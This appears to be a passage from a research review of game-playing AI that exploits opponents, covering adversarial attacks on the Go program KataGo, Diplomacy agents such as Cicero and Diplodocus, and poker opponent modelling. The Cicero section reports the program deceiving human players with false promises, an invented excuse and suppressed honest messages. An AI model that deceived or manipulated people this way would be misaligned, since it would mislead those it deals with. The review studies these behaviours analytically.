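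Wang and colleagues reply that the adversaries would probably not have won many more games even with an accurate model of the human, since they also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. Their study of the adversary's training gives this conjecture some support. Partway through training, the adversary began to win consistently against strong versions of KataGo but lose more often to a very early, weak one. The expert concluded that the weak version also missed the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones.

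If the adversary could better predict a player like that, it could detect that its trap was likely to fail, but it would not gain another way to win. This applies only to adversaries already trained to beat KataGo. One trained against human-like players from the start might have learned other traps.

### From program to person

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a top human player would beat virtually any opponent.

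Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more Go programs.

The adversary did not adapt nearly as well as Pelrine. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won 6 of 9 in a separate set. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero had 4,096 visits per move against Pelrine and up to 40,000 against the adversary. A plausible reason for the gap is that the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies even though it was playing a different program, while Pelrine understood what the trap required and could adjust when the opponent did something unexpected.

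In this case, a person learned from a program how to beat other programs. The skill transferred, but in the opposite direction from the one that matters for exploiting people. The same trap would be of little use against a competent human, who would see that the ring was in danger.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

The adversary's skill depended on the version of KataGo it had trained against. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against an updated KataGo that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the KataGo it had first learned to beat fell from 97% to 56%.

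In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the compute used for the original attack at about 10% of that used to train KataGo, and tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which had been running for more than a year. One new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, using a trick unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from capturing in return. Another adversary used a ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

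Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring. This adversary beat the May 2024 version of KataGo, the newest they tested, in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. This made some attacks much less effective but did not remove the weakness. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually after fairly little training. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

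The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up information about the board by combining data from neighbouring points. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might be better at recognising a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring.

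Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes both types. In a test on 24 recorded games with the cyclic adversary, their network cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they did not train a new adversary against it, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried failed against a newly trained adversary.

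Ju and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that self-play alone explains the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play once convolutional networks were ruled out as the only cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore unusual positions. But both networks in Ju and colleagues' test had learned from a million games between strong human players, and the purely convolutional one was still vulnerable. Strong human players seldom make large rings either, so both kinds of training would leave a network with few examples of them.

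Covering more kinds of attack in training might eventually work, but finding them takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that takes less computing. It searches for game situations in which a program fails, without having to train an adversary.

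People can defend themselves without any of this. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can respond correctly to all of their attacks almost every time.

### Why beating the stronger player does not help against the weaker one

The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary is a clear counterexample to researchers' earlier argument that games like Go should have fewer such cycles among very strong players. If that argument held, KataGo's record against good opponents would be a reasonable guide to its safety against everyone.

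Finding a program's flaw is a different skill from finding a person's. Every reward in the adversary's training depended on how KataGo responded, so the training would not teach it to exploit what people find difficult, such as keeping track of several fights at once, unless KataGo also handled it badly. The strategy it did learn is risky against anyone else, just as betting every hand in poker loses money to an opponent who never folds. It gives up much of the board to build a trap, and if the opponent sees the trap, the adversary is far behind and has few other ways to win.

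*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar cycle in competitive Pokémon, where two players command teams of creatures and choose their moves at the same time. Programs trained in several ways played 100 games against each other with a single team. One program, which had practised against its own past versions, beat a second by 83 to 17. The second had learned to imitate human players before practising in the same way. It beat a third, which had practised against a calculated mix of earlier programs, by the same score. But the third beat the first by 62 to 38.

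The researchers then trained an adversary against each of their four strongest programs. After three million training steps, each adversary won about 100% of its games.

One of those four programs also played people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships. After enough games, strong players could adapt and beat it. Its near-total defeat by an exploiter would have predicted these results poorly, since most people cannot find or use the same weaknesses, at least not quickly.

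No human played against the exploiters themselves. They might do better against people than the Go adversaries did, because each began as a copy of a network trained on human games, while the Go adversaries began with random play. But three million steps of practice against one program could have replaced much of what they had learned from those games. Only matches against people could settle this.

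## Diplomacy agents: self-play where players need allies

The Go adversaries did badly against people because they had practised against only one program. In the board game Diplomacy, programs trained by ordinary self-play can also do badly with people, because they have practised only with copies of themselves. Diplomacy has seven players, and they rarely win without help from rivals. The most successful programs therefore use a model of human play, which can help them cooperate with people, exploit them, or both.

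### How Diplomacy works

Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 with supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Two forces of equal strength block each other, so most attacks need support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. A support order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly.

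In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and no promise is binding. In no-press Diplomacy, they cannot send messages, but they can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking.

Games often end without a winner, in which case most of the studies below score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing by the sum of all players' squares. Players with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score about 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

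### DORA and the problem of conventions

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA uses one neural network to propose a short list of orders for each player and another to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders with regret matching, the rule the poker programs used, and trains both networks on the result. To find good orders that the first network would miss, DORA also makes small changes to promising orders and keeps the changes that improve them.

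The researchers first tested this method on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. They invited top players of this version and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria. As France it averaged 73%, although France wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was clearly better than these players, but an adversary trained against a frozen copy of it won between 86% and 91% of its games, depending on DORA's settings.

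The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that plans from a model of human play. In the seven-player game, they seated one copy of one program with six copies of the other.

| One copy of | With six copies of | Average score of the single copy (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
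| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

Whichever program played alone against six copies of the other did badly, so DORA was neither simply better nor simply worse than SearchBot. If it were better, it should have scored well above 14.3% among the SearchBots, and if it were worse, a lone SearchBot should have done well among the DORAs. A lone DORA did badly even when the other six players were DORAs from a training run that differed only in its random starting point.

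For example, two allies may want to capture a province with an attack that needs one unit to move and the other to support it. The attack succeeds if the western unit moves and the eastern unit supports, or the other way round. It fails if both move or both support. Each of the two successful arrangements is an equilibrium, so a group of copies that always moves the western unit will do well, and so will a group that always moves the eastern one. But if a player from one group is paired with a player from the other, the attack will fail even though each correctly follows its own group's convention.

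Diplomacy has many such choices, including which neighbours make natural allies and which orders count as friendly. Which conventions a program learns depends partly on where its training starts. In the same study, a program that began with networks trained on human games and then practised by self-play averaged 36.3% among six SearchBots but 3.2% among six DORAs.

### SearchBot and the experts who tried to beat it

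SearchBot had already shown that a program could play well using human conventions. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to imitate above-average players, using 46,148 online games. They called this network the blueprint. On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to list likely orders for each player. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among those orders, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint in later turns.

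SearchBot played 116 anonymous no-press games on webDiplomacy, a popular Diplomacy website. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and it ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

The researchers also built a program that targeted the blueprint more directly. It chose its best response on the assumption that the other players would follow the blueprint on the current turn too. Against six copies of the blueprint, this program averaged 69.3%, while SearchBot averaged 52.7%. But the program averaged 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot averaged 17.2% against six copies of the program.

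Gray and colleagues then invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of them faced six copies of the same program. Over 35 games against each program, the experts averaged 39.1% against an older imitation program, 22.5% against the blueprint, and only 5.7% against SearchBot. With each of the seven powers, they practised on the weaker programs before playing SearchBot.

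This is good evidence that SearchBot had no obvious flaw of the kind that lets amateurs beat KataGo. But the six copies shared the same habits, which probably helped them work together, and a lone outsider can score badly for that reason alone, even if SearchBot is exploitable. Thirty-five games is also far less practice than an adversary gets. SearchBot was too slow to train an adversary against, so the researchers used a faster, weaker imitation. The adversary scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, but some of the weaknesses it found may not exist in SearchBot.

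### piKL: planning around human habits

A network that only imitates people copies their mistakes, while a program that only plans may drift away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues combined the two in their 2022 no-press program, Diplodocus, using a method called piKL. It treats each player as trying to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy for the current turn, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, and u(π) is the reward it can expect given what the others do. The strategy τ comes from a human-imitation model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ:

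D(π, τ) = sum over all orders a of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows as π favours orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets how much each departure costs. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best choice is

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected reward from order a.

For example, suppose people in a certain position hold 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking would raise their expected score from 0.20 to 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the formula predicts an attack 15% of the time, which is still close to how people usually play. With λ at 0.01, it predicts an attack 94% of the time. Each player's rewards depend on everyone else's orders, so the program repeats this calculation many times for all seven players.

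People differ in how closely they follow habit, so Diplodocus uses a variant called DiL-piKL, which draws each modelled player's λ at random from a range. After the opening turn, this range runs from 0.0001 to 0.1. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it gives almost no weight to habit. The kind of strategy that results depends on the λ used for the other players and for the program.

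| λ for the modelled players | λ for the program | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Near zero | Near zero | Equilibrium |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to the human-imitation model |
| A mixture of high and low | Near zero | Strong play against a mixture of habitual and calculating players (Diplodocus) |

The imitation model makes blunders that people usually avoid, so a program that plays a pure best response to it will prepare for those blunders and may do worse than expected against people. Diplodocus uses a mixture of λ values, which models people as following their habits most of the time but noticing when a habit would badly hurt their results.

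Bakhtin and colleagues used the same planning method during self-play, so Diplodocus also learned to judge positions from games between human-like players. Its calculations assume that the other players don't know it gives so little weight to habit. They expect an ordinary member of the population, and Diplodocus can take advantage of that. The behaviour it predicts includes both errors, such as leaving a border undefended, and willingness to help an ally.

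### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. During training, Diplodocus-High modelled players who stayed fairly close to human habits, while Diplodocus-Low also modelled players who almost ignored them. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which was trained as a best response to the human-imitation model. Each program played 50 games with six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

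| Player | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Human ranked fifth | 57 | 22% ± 3 | 5 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human and program, who played at least five games, and are based on ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and the country each player controlled. The two versions of Diplodocus also had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Among those who played fewer, one person averaged 35% over two games and another scored 29% in a single game.

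Diplodocus was clearly better than the average participant, but its lead over the best humans was too small to rule out luck, as the researchers acknowledge. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result to discourage collusion, so some may have tried less hard than they would in a serious tournament. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

### Cooperation or exploitation?

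The comparison with DORA gives the best indication of how much the human model helped. Both programs used the same kind of neural network and looked one turn ahead, but Diplodocus's average score was about twice DORA's. The gap of 14 points is nearly three times its standard error of about 5. Diplodocus may have been better at finding allies, at profiting from mistakes, or at both.

BRBot should help to separate these explanations, because it was the program most directly aimed at people's predicted errors. It averaged 10 points more than DORA, about twice the standard error, so a simple best response to human habits seems to have helped. Diplodocus-High averaged 4 points more than BRBot, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. The gap was much clearer in games among programs, most of which combined human imitation with planning. In those games, the two versions of Diplodocus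 averaged 28% and 29%, against 18% for BRBot. Those opponents made fewer blunders than the plain imitation model, which may have left BRBot with fewer errors to exploit.

Three experts also reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three chose a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. One thought BRBot succeeded mainly when its neighbours made severe mistakes. One thought Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate and did well by taking advantage of mistakes, but the other two praised its cooperation. Those two disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called very strong and the other very weak.

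*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a more detailed account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's Diplomacy programs. Zijlstra recalls a game against Diplodocus in which he played Austria and it played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets, which seemed to signal peace, and repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need support. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

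A human player who did this might have planned the betrayal from the start. Diplodocus computes new orders every turn, so it could have supported Austria while that looked profitable and attacked when an opening appeared. One of the expert reviewers also thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn. But the agent's estimate of a position's value comes from many complete games, so it could reflect that trusting neighbours tend to leave openings.

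Zijlstra also remembers Diplodocus opening as Germany with fleets instead of armies, which left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. This looks more like exploitation, since the opening would be dangerous against a player who noticed the weak border. But one expert's memories do not show how often such tactics worked.

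Final scores don't show how much of Diplodocus's advantage came from cooperation and how much came from other players' mistakes. Researchers could count how many centres it captured with another player's support and how many it took because someone had left them undefended. They could also have the same people play versions of the program built on different assumptions about how other players behave. Some cases would still be hard to classify, because an ally who trusts Diplodocus for too long is both cooperating and making a mistake.

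### Cicero: adding conversation

In full-press Diplomacy, a program can also influence people by talking to them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English. The researchers used 40,408 human games, with about 12.9 million messages, to train a language model and a model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation.

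Cicero uses a form of piKL to adjust these predictions according to what would benefit each player. It then picks orders for itself, and orders for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly accept. The language model writes messages to fit this plan. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will retreat 85% of the time and pulls back its own fleet. If England sends a hostile reply, Cicero predicts that England will attack about 90% of the time and prepares its defences. Cicero bases these predictions on both what a player has said and what would benefit them, without explicitly estimating whether a message is a lie.

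Before sending a message, Cicero passes it through several filters. Some remove nonsense or messages that do not fit its plan. Another predicts how everyone would act after reading the message and blocks it if those actions would lower Cicero's expected score. This filter uses a model of people to decide what to tell them, although it can only reject messages, not write better ones. In 127 test situations, experts preferred messages that passed this filter over blocked ones 62% of the time.

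Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games. The researchers did not tell the players that they were facing a program. None of the messages during play suggested that anyone had noticed, though one player said after a game that an account might be a bot.

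These results show that Cicero was much better than the average player in the league, but not how much its messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in two ways. The first was a set of 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. Communication made little difference in these games. The most useful form added about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Communication might matter more with people, who expect their neighbours to talk to them.

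The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats. If everyone had played equally well, it would have won about 14 games on average, and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about one in a hundred.

Cicero's messages were less persuasive than its results might suggest. The researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before negotiating, then checked whether they switched to an order that another player had suggested. People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People switched to the suggested order 21.1% of the time when the suggestion came from another person, and 10.9% of the time when it came from Cicero. But by the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were programs,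 and may have been less willing to listen to them.

To measure deception, the researchers used software to find messages in which a player promised an order and then did not give it. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages in a test sample were real broken promises, so the exact rates are unreliable. The comparison is valid only if the software made similar errors with human and computer writing.

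People nevertheless thought Cicero lied more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, recognising only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. By their own account, people also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

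Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it messaged. They prepared the training data using a model of what players would do if they were telling the truth, so that the language model would learn to match messages to plans. During play, Cicero based its messages on the orders it currently intended to give. The researchers acknowledged that some messages still contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim, saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

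Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own. They found several apparent examples in records of Cicero's games.

Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game that Cicero won as France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero could not have just changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before the promise to England. In another case, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute technical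 failure, Cicero also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Some of the disagreement is about which part of a promise has to be honest. Meta's method tries to match each message to Cicero's orders for the current turn when it sends it, but Cicero can change those orders afterward without telling anyone. For later turns, it fills in the plan with a model that imitates human players, so a promise about the future may reflect only what people tend to say and do in that position. This could explain why Cicero made the promise to England even if it had no long-term plan to betray it. In a test, the filter for messages that contradict the plan caught only 65% of them.

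The promise to England was still false. Park and colleagues' definition depends on whether Cicero regularly caused false beliefs that helped it win. Their examples show that it sometimes did, but they chose the examples from game records and do not give a rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates, but their software checked only for broken promises about specific orders, so it could miss a false offer of alliance or an invented excuse.

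Zijlstra describes a pattern that such software would probably miss. When Cicero planned to attack a player, an honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filters rejected it and Cicero sent nothing. If it later tried to work with that player, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra assumes it learned this from human players, who often make the same excuse after a silence. According to Dharna and colleagues, he found that the excuse "worked surprisingly well" as long as Cicero did not repeat it with the same person.

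The apology was false and helped Cicero, so it fits Park and colleagues' definition if it happened as regularly as Zijlstra remembers. Cicero could have made it without working out that people forgive missed messages. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, not its relationships over the rest of the game. The filters blocked the truth because telling it would have hurt Cicero, and the excuse came from imitating people. Cicero's messages as a whole may still be "largely honest," but the claim that it would never backstab its allies is hard to defend.

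The models behind Cicero may also be useful for defence. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses one of these models, which estimates rewards, to flag proposals in which the other player is likely to be deceptive.

### What successful negotiators say

Knowing which kinds of message tend to succeed helps a program exploit people through conversation. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 games between people. The tactics included discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring.

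Players who used any of the eight tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, with the strongest being 0.24 for discussing moves and 0.20 for building rapport. Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players who are already doing well may also have more allies to talk to, which could explain the correlations. Winners used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

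The researchers then gave three fairly small language models 1,000 situations from human games and asked them to reply to the last message. All three used a different mix of tactics than people did, and had particular trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and reassure each other. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres made the models' style more human. But the models did not play any games, so the study does not show whether writing more like successful players would help them win.

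More recent programs have mostly played against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a language model trained for no-press Diplomacy against several earlier programs, including a version of Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general-purpose language models in the full-press game, where each plays 20 games as France against six copies of a smaller model. OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army while staying on good terms with the other powers. Without messages, it scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 on the study's own scale. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3 played more aggressively when it had made no promises. It made those promises to copies of a single model, and people might respond to them quite differently.

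## Poker agents that learn an opponent's mistakes

The Diplomacy programs relied on a model of human players in general. A poker program can learn about a particular opponent, because the same two players may play hundreds of hands in a row. Researchers at the University of Alberta developed several ways to use those hands without taking large risks. Their programs became good at exploiting other programs, but there is much less evidence that they could exploit people.

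### Building a model from observed hands

The simplest opponent model is a set of counts. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes a program that sorts possible hands into a few groups by strength. For each group and each point in the betting, it counts how often the opponent folded, called and raised. If an opponent with medium-strength cards folded 30 of the 40 times they faced a certain raise, the model predicts a fold 75% of the time. Where it has no observations, it assumes a call. The program then computes a best response to these predictions.

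This takes a lot of hands. With only five groups per betting round, Johanson usually collected a million hands of limit hold'em. Ten thousand were enough to beat a very weak program, but it took 600,000 to break even against one close to equilibrium. Two other programs, Vexbot and BRPlayer, learned during play. *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016) reports that they were generally tested in matches of at least 40,000 hands, more than a person could be expected to play.

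What the program learns also depends on which hands it sees. Johanson's model learned very little from watching an opponent play against a copy of itself, because many situations never came up. The counts became useful when the opponent faced a probing player that never folded and called or raised equally often, though that kind of probing costs money at a real table.

Johanson's training hands included everyone's cards, even after a fold. In a real match, a player whose bet isn't called can usually keep their cards hidden, so a successful bluff looks the same as a strong hand. A model built only from revealed hands will miss most successful bluffs. Bard notes that Vexbot and BRPlayer could end up modeling behavior that no legal strategy could produce.

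People also change how they play, especially if they notice they are being exploited. A program can learn faster by sorting players into fewer categories, but it then treats some players as alike when they differ in ways that matter.

### Why a best response is brittle

Johanson modelled seven Alberta poker programs, computed a best response to each model, and played these responses against all seven programs and an equilibrium strategy. Each response beat the program it was designed to exploit. The response to Attack60, a very weak program, won 2.17 big blinds per hand from it, while the equilibrium strategy won 0.093.

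Against every other opponent, the same response lost between 305 and 701 thousandths per hand. It lost the most to Attack80, which is closely related to its target, and folding every hand would lose only slightly more, at 750. The response to Attack80 in turn lost 557 to Attack60. Johanson's averages include each response's large win over its own target, but none of the seven responses averaged more than 3 thousandths per hand across all opponents, compared with 56 for the equilibrium strategy.

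These responses are similar to the Go adversaries that beat KataGo but lost to a novice. In poker, however, researchers can compute how much safety an agent gives up for each increase in profit.

### Restricted Nash response

A restricted Nash response treats the model as possibly wrong. The program imagines a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p, and otherwise can play in whatever way hurts the program most. It then uses regret minimisation to find an equilibrium of this modified game. For the program, this means choosing the strategy σ that maximises

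p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × (the lowest u(σ, τ) over all opponent strategies τ)

where u is the program's average winnings. Setting p to 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the cases in between. Suppose a win adds one point, a loss subtracts one, and the model predicts that the opponent always throws rock.

| Value of p | Best plan | Average against always rock | Average against the worst opponent |
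|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each shape a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | +1 | −1 |

The middle plan gets two thirds of the possible profit for one third of the risk by dropping scissors, which loses to rock, and keeping some rock as protection against an opponent who switches to scissors. A player who randomly mixed the other two plans would get only 0.33 points of profit for the same risk.

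Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, no strategy with the same exploitability as a restricted Nash response earns more against the model of the opponent.

Johanson tested this in limit hold'em by choosing p so that each response was exploitable by at most about 0.1 big blinds per hand in the simplified game used to compute it. The table shows the results against four of the seven programs. PsOpti4 and Smallbot2298 were the group's strongest near-equilibrium programs built with older methods. The last two columns give each response's worst result against the other programs and the equilibrium strategy.

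| Target | Equilibrium play wins | Restricted Nash response wins | Best response wins | Restricted Nash response, worst result elsewhere | Best response, worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | −23 | −231 |
| Smallbot2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | −11 | −50 |
| Attack80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | −29 | −557 |
| Attack60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | −45 | −701 |

Against PsOpti4, the restricted response kept about half of the extra profit available from exploitation and cut the worst-case loss by 90%. It gave up more of the extra profit against the two weak programs, but still won about six or seven times as much as equilibrium play. Most of the safety comes from allowing a small chance that the opponent model is wrong. Johanson reports that lowering p from 1 to 0.99 for PsOpti4, or to 0.95 for Attack80, greatly reduced exploitability with little loss of profit.

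### Trusting the model where there is data

Restricted Nash response uses the same p everywhere, although a model built from counts is much more reliable in some situations than others. A program may have seen an opponent's first action thousands of times and their reply to a third raise only once. It would still give the model the same weight in both situations, and even in those where it has no observations and assumes the opponent calls.

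Johanson and Bowling addressed this in 2009 with data-biased response, which sets a separate level of confidence for each situation. One rule that worked well in their tests, as Bard reports it, was

confidence = Pmax × min(1, n/10)

where n is the number of times the program has observed the opponent in that situation and Pmax is a ceiling chosen in advance. With a ceiling of 0.8, ten or more observations give a confidence of 0.8, three give 0.24, and none give zero. In a situation it has never observed, the program therefore prepares for the most damaging reply. For models built from observed hands, this method won more than restricted Nash response and was less exploitable.

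### Choosing among prepared responses

Both methods take too long to run during a hold'em match, so the Alberta group computed several responses in advance and had the program identify which one worked.

Johanson tried this with teams of four responses and a standard rule for dividing play between the response that had done best so far and those that needed more testing. In matches of 1,000 hands, a team of best responses often lost more by trying the wrong members than it gained from finding the right one. A team of restricted Nash responses could try its members with smaller losses. It also won more than equilibrium play against two programs from other research groups, although none of its members had trained against them.

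Bard developed the idea further and called it implicit modelling. The program does not predict the opponent's actions at all. It estimates how much each prepared response would have won, including the responses it did not use. After every hand, it calculates

estimated winnings of a response = actual result × (probability that the response would have made the same choices) / (probability that the program made them)

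If the program bet with probability 0.5 and one of its responses would have bet with probability 0.8, the result is multiplied by 1.6 when estimating that response's winnings. The opponent's probabilities cancel out, so the program does not need to know them. Bard also counted other hands the program could have held and points at which it could have folded, so each hand played provided information about many situations. The program then played a mixture of its responses, giving more weight to those with higher estimated winnings.

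Bard built data-biased responses to 13 programs from a 2010 poker competition, using at least 8.4 million hands for each, and selected four responses that covered most of the opportunities for profit. The resulting program played the 2011 entrants in matches of 3,000 hands. It won an average of 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand, enough for first place. The program the group had actually entered won 224 thousandths and finished third.

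The skill therefore transferred to programs that had not been used in training, within matches short enough for a person to play. But some of the entrants were very weak. One had lost 738 thousandths per hand in the original competition, about what it would have lost by folding every hand. The competition also ranked entrants by total winnings, which rewards large wins over weak players. In a similar event in 2007, the winner lost to each of the next three finishers.

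### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The methods so far limit how much a program can lose per hand, but a small loss on every hand adds up. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed algorithms for safe exploitation that guarantee at least the equilibrium result on average over the whole match. Bard describes how these algorithms risk only "gifts", the expected value they have already gained from an opponent's errors.

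For example, suppose an opponent has made mistakes worth 3 chips on average to an equilibrium player. The program can now choose the strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent, as long as that strategy would lose no more than 3 chips to the worst possible opponent. If it risks 2 chips and the opponent takes full advantage, it has 1 left to risk. Once that is gone, it returns to equilibrium play. The calculation uses expected values, so winning chips through a lucky card does not increase the amount the program can risk.

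An opponent whose only mistake is mixing reasonable actions in the wrong proportions gives no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always throws rock loses nothing on average against an equilibrium player, so the program can never safely start throwing more paper. Bard considers this safety requirement too restrictive for games in which exploiting an opponent matters. Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments in Kuhn poker also revealed both players' cards after every hand, which makes modelling an opponent much easier than in normal play. With hidden cards, the program would have to be more cautious about what it counts as a gift.

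### AlphaExploitem

The Alberta programs used counts and separately computed responses. AlphaExploitem, the 2026 program that reads earlier hands against its current opponent, learns to recognise and exploit errors in a single training process. Murgoci and colleagues trained it by trial and error against three groups of opponents:

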